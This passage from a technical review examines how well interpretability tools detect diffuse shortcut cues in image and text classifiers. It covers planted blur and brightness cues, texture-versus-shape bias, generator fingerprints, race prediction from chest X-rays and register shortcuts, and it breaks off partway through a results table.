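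Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned tools before any real investigation, by training a model that must use a known cue and checking that the tools highlight it. They apply the same approach to text.

### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands (used to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (used to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each cue marked one class. The researchers used their spurious score, rather than scrambled labels, to confirm that the models relied on the cue.

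They then compared maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and above 0.75 as high.

The *known-cue measure* scores how closely a shortcut model's map of an image containing the cue matches an ideal map that marks only the cue, so a high score is good. The *unknown-cue measure* scores how closely the shortcut model's map matches a normal model's map for an image without the cue. A high score is bad, because an inspector who never sees the cue would find nothing unusual about the shortcut model. The *false-alarm measure* makes the same comparison for an image that contains the cue. A high score is again bad, because the normal model looks as suspicious as the shortcut model.

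The table gives the lowest and highest scores among four methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative signals.

| Images | Known cue, tag | Known cue, blur | Unknown cue, blur | False alarm, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.58 |
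| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.33–0.71 | 0.47–0.73 |

In each dataset, the best known-cue score for blur is well below the worst score for the tag. The models relied heavily on both cues, so this result supports the weak form of the claim, that the tools show a diffuse cue less clearly than a localized one.

Some of the gap may come from the similarity measure. The ideal map for a blurred background is a large solid area. If a map's scores all fell inside that area but were scattered in specks, its SSIM with the ideal map would still be low. Another table in the appendix reports scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for hand X-ray models that rely on blur, on a measure labelled SISM-GT. This measure also appears to compare maps with the ideal one, and if it does, the two tables contradict each other. The paper bases its conclusions on the lower figures.

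The high scores for the tag also overstate how well the maps detect reliance on it, since the maps highlighted the tag largely because it was in the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared the same ideal map with a tagged image's map from a normal model, which does not rely on the tag. With the plain gradient, the normal model scored 0.56 for hand X-rays, compared with 0.65 for the shortcut model. For dogs, it scored 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the shortcut model.

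Clark and colleagues confirmed this with a better control. They trained networks to tell dogs from cats, using a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. They trained a second set of networks with the watermark on half the photographs of each animal, so that it was familiar but useless for telling them apart, and a third set without the watermark. The first set's score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common in both classes, which shows that these networks relied on it.

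For five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in how strongly the attribution map highlighted the area. Whether the network had learned that the watermark was useful or useless explained only 2% or 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark most for networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, also highlighted it.

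So the tag and the blur differ partly in how conspicuous they are, not in how well the maps detect reliance on them. This still matters in practice, because an investigator who sees a highlighted tag has something to test, even if the suspicion turns out to be false, while one who sees a poor map of a blur may never think to test for it.

The unknown-cue scores are hard to interpret. Except with guided backpropagation, the shortcut and normal models' maps were only weakly similar, but two normal models trained from different random starting weights may also produce different maps, and the scores do not measure how different. Someone who compared the shortcut and normal models' maps might see a difference, but an investigator usually has only one model to inspect.

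### Concept vectors and influential training images

Attribution scores can fail on a blur because they divide credit for the prediction among pixels. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) avoids this problem by measuring how a class's score depends on a direction in the model's activations. Adebayo and colleagues fitted each direction 100 times to guard against chance results.

When the researchers supplied examples of the cue, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur. Dilution across pixels cannot explain this. Perhaps no single direction represented the blur well in the layers they examined, or a local slope did not capture how the class score responded to it. This is some of the most direct evidence that a feature method can have trouble with a diffuse cue even when the user names it, although it comes from one kind of blur and one method.

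When the researchers tested only the concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results did not distinguish shortcut models from normal ones. They also tried ACE, which finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping them. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Because ACE starts from segments, it is still searching for features that have a location.

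*Influence functions* did detect blur. They estimate how much the model's error on a test image would change if a particular training image had more weight. For all three cues, when a test image contained the cue, more of the most influential training images shared it in a shortcut model than in a normal model. The method compares whole images, so the cue doesn't need to have a location.

However, the investigator must choose a test image with the blur, then notice that the most influential training images are also blurred. A common check on influence functions might even reassure the investigator, because it measures the share of the most influential images that belong to the same class as the test image, and this share rose in the shortcut models. The researchers also calculated influence on simpler linear models trained to imitate the networks, whose outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with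 those of the networks.

### What people conclude from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers assigned participants at random to be told or not told about possible shortcuts. The median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut were:

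| Explanation | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw TCAV results and received a warning rejected the shortcut models. Adebayo and colleagues credit TCAV with this success only when the cue is visible, which excludes the blur.

Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3. But a 3 is weak evidence that someone has detected a shortcut. People who saw influence functions without a warning also gave normal models a 3, as did every group that received a warning except the SmoothGrad group, which gave them a 4.

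### Differences that people do not see

People may overlook evidence in a map. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this by replacing the human inspector with a trained classifier. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in images of simple shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. The noise affected every pixel, so it was not confined to any one region.

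For each cue, the researchers trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the method's explanations of 70 models in each group, and tested it on the remaining 60 models. The classifier's accuracy in this test is the method's score, and 0.5 means it found no usable difference.

A perfect classifier's average loss, in bits, would be 1 minus the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two sets of explanations. The divergence is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. Real classifiers were too imperfect to estimate the divergence well, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

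| Explanation | Shapes | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients maps | dSprites | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients maps | 3dshapes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | dSprites | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Influential training images | 3dshapes | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | dSprites | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Extracted concepts | 3dshapes | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

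The maps distinguished shortcut models from normal ones for all three cues, but less well for noise. The difference was large on dSprites and very small on 3dshapes. On 3dshapes, the classifier was right 98% of the time even for noise-free images from classes that the noise never marked. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such maps that would alert a person.

They also criticized Adebayo and colleagues' measures. On a toy task with a planted stripe, they calculated a known-cue score of 1.000 for ideal maps and 0.965 for maps made of pure noise. The classifier's accuracy was 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the noise, which clearly showed that the noise was worthless.

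These results count against the strong form of the claim, because even a cue that covers the whole image can leave traces in attribution maps. They help much less with finding an unknown cue. The classifier needed 140 models whose reliance on the cue was already known, and an investigator who could train these would already have thought of the cue. The classifier also outputs only "shortcut" or "normal", which does not identify the cue.

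The overview of the method describes the normal models' training data as clean. If those models were not trained on any noisy images, the classifier may have detected some general effect of training on noise rather than reliance on it. Ruling this out would require training the normal models on equally noisy images in which the noise did not predict the class, like the familiar but useless watermark in the study by Clark and colleagues.

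### When the cue covers the whole image

The share of attribution that a map gives to a cue's region becomes less informative as the region grows. Random scores give 40% to a region that covers 40% of the image and 90% to one that covers 90%. If the cue covers the whole image, every map gets a perfect score, even one drawn for a different model. Zhou and colleagues mention this problem and require cues that change only part of the input. Comparison with an ideal map also fails for an even tint, because the ideal map would be uniform and a blank map would match it perfectly.

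The blur, brightness and hue cues in these experiments therefore all have boundaries, and a network might rely on the boundary instead of the property itself. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025), one planted cue was a black circular frame like the view through a microscope, and the models focused mainly on its border. A network trained on images of birds with blurred surroundings could similarly rely on the circular edge where the blur begins. Blur from a scanner has no such edge, so the existing tests may be easier than the real problem.

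Some newer methods still depend on regions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and compares the rankings of three models with a statistical test over the whole dataset. A cue that adds the same amount of attribution to every block does not change the ranking. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) notes that common approaches, such as saliency maps, find only shortcuts that people can see, like text, watermarks and patches of colour.

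Clark and colleagues planted a cue that covers the whole image. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. They adjusted the lightness of every photograph to follow a standard distribution with a mean of 0.5. For one set of networks, they darkened half of the animal photographs to a mean of about 0.33 and lightened half of the vehicle photographs to about 0.67. For a second set, they darkened a quarter and lightened a quarter of each class, so lightness did not predict the class. For a third set, they left every photograph at the standard distribution.

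The first set of networks relied on lightness. They scored 0.97 on similar photographs, but only 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. The second set scored about 0.89 in both cases.

Since the cue was not confined to one region of the image, Clark and colleagues measured the ratio of the attribution given to lightness values to the average for all three kinds of value. With four of the five methods, this ratio was higher for lightened photographs and lower for darkened ones in all three sets of networks, whether or not they relied on lightness. At least for integrated gradients, this is probably because a baseline of zero tends to give lighter pixels more attribution.

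The fifth method, deconvolution, did better. It gave slightly more attribution to lightness in both darkened and lightened photographs, but only for the networks that relied on lightness. The other methods' scores for dark, normal and light photographs also differed somewhat more for those networks. The scores thus contained some evidence of the cue, but an investigator would have had to group them by lightness and compare networks to find it.

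The ratio is also an imprecise measure of reliance. Lightness values carry the outlines of animals and vehicles as well as the overall brightness, so a network that ignored overall brightness would still need them. A correct method might therefore give lightness a similar share whether or not the network relied on overall brightness. The experiment is stronger evidence that the scores failed to reveal the shortcut than that they were wrong.

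Another way to test a map without a known region is to remove whatever it highlights and measure the effect, as Kuturin and colleagues did with their detector of AI-generated photographs. They compared each map with random maps and with maps made without using the detector, such as a blob in the centre of the frame. On the fully generated photographs, the central blob did worse than random. The results also depended on the detector. With an earlier version that classified 96 out of 100 edited photographs as real, no map beat a random one.

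This test has a different weakness. If a cue were perfectly even, removing any region would have the same effect as removing any other of the same size, so even an accurate map could not beat a random one. The eight kinds of map that passed on fully generated photographs must therefore have highlighted places where the evidence was stronger.

Pahde and colleagues came closer to finding a whole-image cue without being told what it was. They brightened some chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart and trained networks on the altered dataset. They classified brightness and colour shifts as "non-localizable", and scored localization for only two other cues, a timestamp and the microscope frame.

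The search for the brightness cue used two methods that group images by how the network processes them. SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis) originally clustered saliency maps, which works only if a cue appears in similar places across images. A later version clusters neurons' contributions. PCX (Prototypical Concept-based eXplanations) also uses neurons' contributions and ignores where in the image they come from, so a cue spread across the input can still stand out if particular neurons respond to it.

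Pahde and colleagues report that both SpRAy and PCX detected the brightness cue easily. The cue was not clearly visible in a third analysis, which grouped neurons instead of images. That analysis did find neurons that responded to a bluish tint in a network trained to detect skin cancer.

In each case, a person still had to look at a group of images or neurons, identify what its members had in common, and decide whether that feature was medically relevant. People can see extra brightness or a blue tint when they look at many such images together. A difference in compression could produce an equally distinct group without anyone being able to tell what set it apart.

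## Texture, frequency and colour cues in ordinary image models

Researchers studying an ordinary image classifier don't know in advance which cues to look for, as they would if they had planted them. They have discovered texture, frequency and colour cues mostly by altering images and measuring how the classifier's predictions change. Saliency maps have contributed little to these discoveries.

### Cats with elephant skin

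In the 2010s, many researchers believed that convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters, recognize objects by shape. They thought early layers detected edges, and later layers combined them into parts such as wheels and then into whole objects. Some evidence came from visualizations of the later layers, which often highlighted object parts.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether shape or texture matters more to these networks. They define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles counts as a texture even though each bottle has a shape.

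The first experiments removed texture from photographs by turning them into black silhouettes or edge drawings. Networks recognized these far less well than people did. But the networks had trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, so they may have done worse because silhouettes and drawings were unfamiliar.

The researchers therefore built *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which keeps an image's layout but changes its local statistics to match those of a second image. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for an image of a cat with elephant skin.

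People and four networks sorted 1,280 such images into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share matching the shape was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

Training could reverse the preference for texture. The researchers made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape in 81% of its answers.

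They also tested BagNets, networks that process an image only through small windows and cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five predictions included the right category for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. On Stylized-ImageNet, a BagNet trained on those images scored only 10.0%. Tiny patches of ordinary photographs therefore contain a great deal of evidence about the category, but the results do not show that a network with access to the whole image relies on it.

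### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to the cue-conflict test on several grounds. The transferred textures also contained colours and pieces of shape, such as recognizable parts of a chair. Style transfer covered the background as well as the object, so the texture occupied more of the image than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

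They also distinguish preference from reliance. A network may prefer texture when texture and shape conflict, because texture is more prominent, and still rely on shape to classify an ordinary photograph. To measure reliance, they weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained.

They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale, and disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid mainly breaks up the outline of the whole object, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up its parts. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images, for people and three of the networks.

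| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Modern training reduced this drop, and CLIP's results were close to people's. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for texture, and that the older ones depend heavily on local shape.

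The comparison between 28% and 80% is uneven because the alterations differed in strength. By the researchers' own measures, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. Shuffling a six-by-six grid left only 18% of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape might have reduced the network's accuracy by more than a fifth. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods weaken cues without eliminating them and can introduce artifacts.

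Even so, the shuffling result changes how to interpret the BagNet experiment. Each piece of a six-by-six grid is about 37 pixels wide, and a BagNet with 33-pixel windows has the right category in its top five guesses for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs. The pieces therefore probably contain enough evidence for a network that has learned to use them separately, but the basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when they were shuffled. It evidently relied on how neighbouring pieces fit together, or at least could not classify images well without it.

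### Do cue-conflict images separate the cues?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question whether the cue-conflict images cleanly separate shape from texture. If they did, networks that recognized a category well from its shape in these images should also recognize it well from silhouettes and edge drawings. This held for edge drawings but not for silhouettes. Accuracy on the transferred textures was also related to accuracy on the shape images, which suggests that the textures still contained some shape information.

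People had trouble with the images too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify the shape or the texture, and measured how well they agreed on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories instead of a short list, they named the shape in 4% of cases, the texture in 21%, and usually neither.

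The usual shape score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognizes either shapes or textures. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The score may therefore rise only because the network has become worse at recognizing textures.

Kim and colleagues replaced the mixed images with separate images of shapes and textures, from 20 categories that people can identify by one or the other, such as clocks and strawberries. They scored each network by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct category in the network's full list of guesses. If S is this average for shapes and T is the average for textures, the texture preference is

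T / (S + T)

For the standard ResNet-50 this is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

The new score measures how well a network can use each cue in isolation, separately from which cue it prefers. However, a network that can recognize a strawberry from its surface alone might still use the outline when both are available. The score also depends on the chosen categories, since easier textures would raise T. A value near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the two cues equally on ordinary photographs.

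It is still true that ResNet-50 follows texture more often than shape in cue-conflict images, and that training data can change this. But the broader claim that convolutional networks recognize photographs mainly by texture no longer holds. Kim and colleagues also say the suppression test does not fully account for low-level texture, so exactly how much the networks rely on texture remains uncertain, but both newer studies point to substantial use of shape.

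Local shape is much less diffuse than texture, so a saliency map can highlight an eye or a wheel and show a person roughly what the network used. If photograph classifiers rely mostly on such parts, their saliency maps may be more informative than the texture result suggested.

### Photographs, medical images and land seen from above

The most important cue depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each of photographs, medical images and remote-sensing images, which show land from aircraft or satellites. They made each alteration to the images gradually stronger and measured accuracy on a scale where 0 was chance and 1 was accuracy on the original images.

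On photographs, shuffling reduced performance the most, while removing texture or colour had little effect. When the researchers weakened two cues at once, networks did best with shape intact, worse with only texture intact, and almost no better than chance with only colour intact.

On medical images, colour mattered more. Converting the images to greyscale greatly reduced performance on most of the datasets, which include stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. It could not affect the chest X-rays, which are already grey. Texture mattered moderately for tissue and blood cells but very little for skin lesions and retinal images.

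The remote-sensing networks depended most on texture, and noticeably on colour. This makes sense because a field or a residential area has no characteristic outline and differs from its neighbours mainly in surface pattern. A saliency map that highlights the entire field would not show which property of the field the network uses.

Colour in a medical image can also be either evidence or a shortcut. The colour of a stained cell may be relevant to the diagnosis, but a difference in staining between two laboratories is not. Converting the image to greyscale removes both, so the test can show how much the network relies on colour, but not whether it relies on the relevant colour or the staining difference.

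### Filtering by frequency

Researchers can alter an image more precisely by removing some of the waves that compose it. They use the Fourier transform to convert pixels to frequency coefficients, as described earlier, and arrange the coefficients with the slowest waves at the centre. A *low-pass filter* sets the coefficients outside a central circle to zero, which leaves broad shapes and blurs the image. A *high-pass filter* sets those inside the circle to zero, which leaves fine detail. The inverse transform then converts the remaining coefficients back into an image.

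Giving filtered images to a network trained on ordinary ones tests whether it relies on the removed frequencies, although it may also fail because the filtered images differ from its training images. Training a new network on filtered images tests whether the remaining frequencies contain enough information for the task, but the new network may succeed by using information that the original network never used.

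*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) studies *frequency shortcuts*, in which a network classifies images by a few distinctive frequencies. On synthetic images with biases planted in different frequency bands, networks tended to find simple solutions, and what they learned first depended on which frequencies, high or low, best distinguished the classes. On other images, the shortcuts could involve either texture or shape, so shortcuts are not the same as high-frequency cues.

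Some of these shortcuts also worked on test images from other datasets. This makes the common practice of testing on new data a less reliable check that a network has learned something general, because the new data may share the same shortcut. Larger networks and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images) did not fully prevent the shortcuts.

### Fingerprints of image generators

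Networks that identify which AI model generated an image provide a clear example of a diffuse cue. This task is also called attribution, but it is distinct from attribution methods that score an image's pixels.

Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, trained a small network to identify which of 25 generators had made an image, using generators that had all received the same captions. The network cuts an image into patches of 64 by 64 pixels, scores each patch separately and averages the scores. It identified the right generator for 98.9% of images.

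To find out what it used, the researchers filtered the test images without retraining the network. Accuracy survived the loss of low frequencies, which contain most of what a person sees in a picture, and collapsed with the loss of high frequencies. They then transplanted the high frequencies of one image, the donor, into another, the host:

new image = low frequencies of host + α × high frequencies of donor

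The host was a real photograph, a plain grey field or an image from a different generator. For all three kinds of host, the network increasingly attributed the image to the donor's generator as α increased. This is stronger evidence than filtering alone, because adding the signal produced that attribution even in a grey field with no content to interpret.

They also cut the donor's high frequencies into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and shuffled the blocks before the transplant. The network still tended to classify the image as coming from the donor's generator, though less strongly. Most of the signal therefore does not depend on the position of the blocks, as expected of a texture. Shuffling may have weakened the signal by breaking patterns larger than a block or by adding edges between blocks.

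A diffuse cue can also be present in almost every patch and still be easier to detect from a larger sample. In tests on 20 of the generators with less training data, a network identified the generator from a single 16-pixel patch 69.8% of the time. Averaging over all such patches in an image raised this to 96.3%. A network that took the entire image as one input reached only 51.7%, perhaps because it had far fewer training examples than a network that treats each patch as a separate example.

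Livne and colleagues establish what the network responds to in the images, but they do not know how much of the fingerprint comes from a generator's weights and how much from its settings, such as the number of steps it takes to produce an image.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, studied four leading open generators. A ResNet-50 correctly identified the generator of every test image, while people choosing between two generators were right 62.61% of the time. Shuffling patches of 32 by 32 pixels reduced the network's accuracy only to 99.43%.

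They then tried to identify the cue by calculating statistics from the images and training a small classifier on those alone. A classifier given just 38 texture statistics was 99.76% accurate. Some count how often particular shades of grey occur next to each other, and others record the variety of shades in small neighbourhoods. Like the smoothness model described earlier, these statistics depend on relationships between nearby pixels.

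Other statistics worked nearly as well by themselves. For example, frequency alone gave 99.67% accuracy and colour alone gave 93.28%. To see which ones a classifier used when it had all 225 statistics, the researchers swapped one group of values at a time between test images. Swapping the texture values lowered accuracy from 99.84% to 89.51%, the largest drop of any group. Swapping the frequency values lowered it only to 99.31%, probably because the other statistics contained much the same information.

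Livne and colleagues' network failed without high frequencies, but Peng and colleagues' networks still reached 100% on heavily blurred images and 84.74% on images reduced to 2 by 2 pixels. Unlike Livne and colleagues, Peng and colleagues retrained their networks on the degraded images. A generator leaves traces at many scales, and a network that can use the fine ones may not learn the rest. A network retrained without the cue it relied on may therefore learn to use another.

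### Race in chest X-rays

The X-ray study by Gichoya and colleagues used both kinds of test. Their networks predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUC of about 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team first ruled out several simple explanations. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and from disease labels at most 0.61. Bone density differs somewhat between groups, but clipping the brightest pixels to hide this difference left the AUC at about 0.95.

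They then filtered the images and trained new networks on them. With a low-pass filter, performance stayed high until the filter kept only the frequencies within a diameter of about 10, by which point the images were badly blurred. With a high-pass filter, performance stayed high even when the filter removed all frequencies within a diameter of 100. Radiologists could not tell that these images were X-rays. Performance was better than chance even with images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels.

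These tests show that many frequency bands contain information about race, but they don't show that one network uses them all, because the networks were trained on filtered images. When the researchers trained a network on ordinary X-rays and blurred only the test images, its AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72. That network may have relied mostly on fine detail, or it may have done worse because blurred X-rays were unfamiliar.

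Masking did not clearly locate the cue either. Networks did better on the parts of the image outside the lungs than on the lungs alone, but best on the whole image. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports results for networks trained on one cell of a three-by-three grid, which show that the information is widespread but uneven. The AUC for telling White patients from others was 0.87 or 0.88 with any cell from the top row but 0.60 with the middle cell of the bottom row.

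The team also made Grad-CAM maps, which five radiologists examined. No region consistently explained the predictions, and the researchers describe the maps as "non-contributory". When they covered each map's highlighted area with a rectangle and retested the network, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

This result shows that the highlighted area did not contain all the evidence. It does not show that the maps were wrong, since a fall from about 0.98 to 0.67 would be large. But a rectangle big enough to cover every highlighted pixel might also hide much of the chest. Comparing it with random rectangles of the same size would show whether the maps had highlighted especially important areas.

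Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) later identified part of the signal by discarding all spatial information. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, they reduced each of about 299,000 X-rays to a count of the pixels at each shade of grey. These counts don't record where any pixel was, so they don't show anatomy. A classifier trained on the counts alone to predict self-reported race reached an AUC of 0.77.

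That is well short of 0.98, so structure in the image probably also contributes. But a whole-input statistic does contain some of the information, which a saliency map could not have revealed. Gichoya and colleagues had found no usable signal in the average brightness of different tissues, so the signal seems to lie in the detailed distribution of greys.

Researchers disagree about which cues networks use to predict race from X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the networks relied on differences in how hospitals take X-rays, because they still predicted race well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites later work by William Lotter, which found that technical factors, such as the patient's position relative to the machine, contribute substantially.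 *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a system for describing differences between sets of X-rays in words, attributes the predictions largely to such non-biological factors. These differences are only possible explanations until someone changes them in the images and checks whether the prediction changes too. The patient's position could also vary within a single hospital, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

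Researchers disagree about whether diagnostic networks use race. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that they do, citing earlier evidence that diagnostic accuracy differs between racial groups. Sutariya and Petersen report that such differences tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the distribution of diseases. They also cite studies by Ben Glocker and colleagues, in which diagnostic networks contained about as much information about race as a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. If so, training for diagnosis added little information about race, and the networks relied on race only slightly or not at all.

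Sutariya and Petersen tried to reduce the information about race in X-rays by altering the images before training. They trained diagnostic networks, froze them, and trained a new final layer to predict race from their activations. Cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs barely changed the AUC for race on images from the original hospital (0.641 with cropping, 0.639 without). On images from another hospital, cropping lowered the AUC from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and their immediate surroundings lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but also made diagnosis noticeably worse. These modest effects are consistent with a cue present both inside and outside the lungs.

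In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks predicted race from magnetic resonance images of the heart. Interpretability methods indicated that the networks were mainly using areas outside the heart, and cropping the images tightly around it reduced accuracy almost to chance. The methods could correctly identify the evidence, and cropping could confirm the result, because the evidence had a location, even if it covered a large area.

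### Attribution scores for wavelets

Kasmi and colleagues combine the two approaches by systematically altering an image's frequencies, using the wavelets introduced earlier, and turning the results into attribution scores.

Their method begins by splitting the image with a pair of filters. The high-pass filter extracts the finest details, in separate sets for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The low-pass filter leaves a smoother version of the image, which the method shrinks to half its width and height. It then keeps splitting and shrinking the smoother image in the same way. The finest level contains details 1 to 2 pixels across, the next level details of 2 to 4 pixels, and the next details of 4 to 8 pixels. The final split also leaves a small, blurred copy of the image.

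The method lays a grid of 28 by 28 cells over these coefficients, weakens random combinations of cells, converts the result back into an image and records the classifier's output. After many repetitions, it calculates a *total Sobol index* for each cell k:

score of cell k = (1/2N) × Σ [f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ)]² ÷ V

Here Aⱼ is one of N randomly altered images, Cⱼ is the same image with a new random setting for cell k only, and V is the variance of the output over the random alterations. The score is the share of the output's variance that involves cell k, alone or in combination with other cells.

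For a photograph of a fox, the map showed that the classifier used the fox's ear at several scales but its hind leg only at the scale of 4 to 8 pixels, which corresponds to the leg's overall shape. An ordinary saliency map would only have highlighted both places.

Kasmi and colleagues tested the wavelet scores on 100 ImageNet photographs and four networks. They removed random groups of features and checked whether each group's total score predicted the fall in output. The correlation was between 0.105 and 0.197, compared with 0.112 to 0.137 for integrated gradients, and the wavelet scores did better on three of the four networks. Merging the scales into an ordinary pixel map lowered the correlation to between −0.037 and 0.020. The benefit therefore came from keeping the scales separate, but even the best of these correlations is weak.

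They also compared networks by adding up the importance of each scale. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image relied more on coarse scales than ordinary networks did. This result agrees with earlier Fourier studies and shows that the scores can reveal a broad difference in what networks use. A harder test would plant a cue at a known scale and check whether the map shows it, as researchers have done with blur and brightness.

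Some of the problems with pixel maps remain. A texture that covers the whole image is still spread over many cells, since the finest level alone has 588 of the 784 cells. Adding the scores within each scale combines the evidence, but total Sobol indices do not sum to a fixed amount. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if two cells are both present, and each is independently present half the time. The output's variance is 3/16. Varying one cell at random while holding the other fixed produces an average variance of 1/8, so each cell scores (1/8) ÷ (3/16) = 2/3, and the two scores sum to 4/3.

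The scores would be exactly the same if either cell were enough by itself, so, like Shapley values, they cannot be used to tell whether evidence is necessary or replaceable. Because the formula squares the differences, the scores also do not show whether a cell counts for or against the class.

The method is also of little use for colour. It alters an image's red, green and blue channels together, so it cannot separate a tint from a change in brightness. Both appear mainly in the small blurred copy that remains after the last split. If two textures share a scale, as fur and grass often do, the map would not show which one the classifier had learned. To find out, an investigator would have to replace one texture with the other.

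## Style and register cues in text classifiers and language models

Register is one of the most diffuse cues in a text, because someone who writes a formal review usually writes all of it formally. It can also happen to correlate with a label. Professional critics tend to write more formally than casual reviewers and to give lower ratings, so a model trained to predict ratings could learn to associate formal language with low ratings.

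### Formal and casual rewrites

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted this kind of shortcut in text. One of their datasets contains comments labelled neutral, amused, joyful or excited. They had the language model Llama 2 70B rewrite each comment in a formal or casual register while keeping its meaning. In the training data, they used the formal version for none of the neutral comments, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. A normal test set had the same pattern, while a reversed test set had the opposite one, so its excited comments were all casual and its neutral comments all formal.

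The language model BERT, trained on these comments, correctly classified 89.1% of the normal test set but only 30.2% of the reversed one. The researchers repeated the test with several other cues, and with restaurant and shop reviews rated from one to five stars. One cue was the style of William Shakespeare or Ernest Hemingway. The others were more localized: the word "honestly", any of 15 phrases with the same meaning, and an opening sentence that named either a country or a city as the place of writing.

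| Planted cue | Emotions, normal | Emotions, reversed | Reviews, normal | Reviews, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.914 | 0.203 | 0.634 | 0.364 |
| Any of 15 similar phrases | 0.910 | 0.502 | 0.635 | 0.448 |
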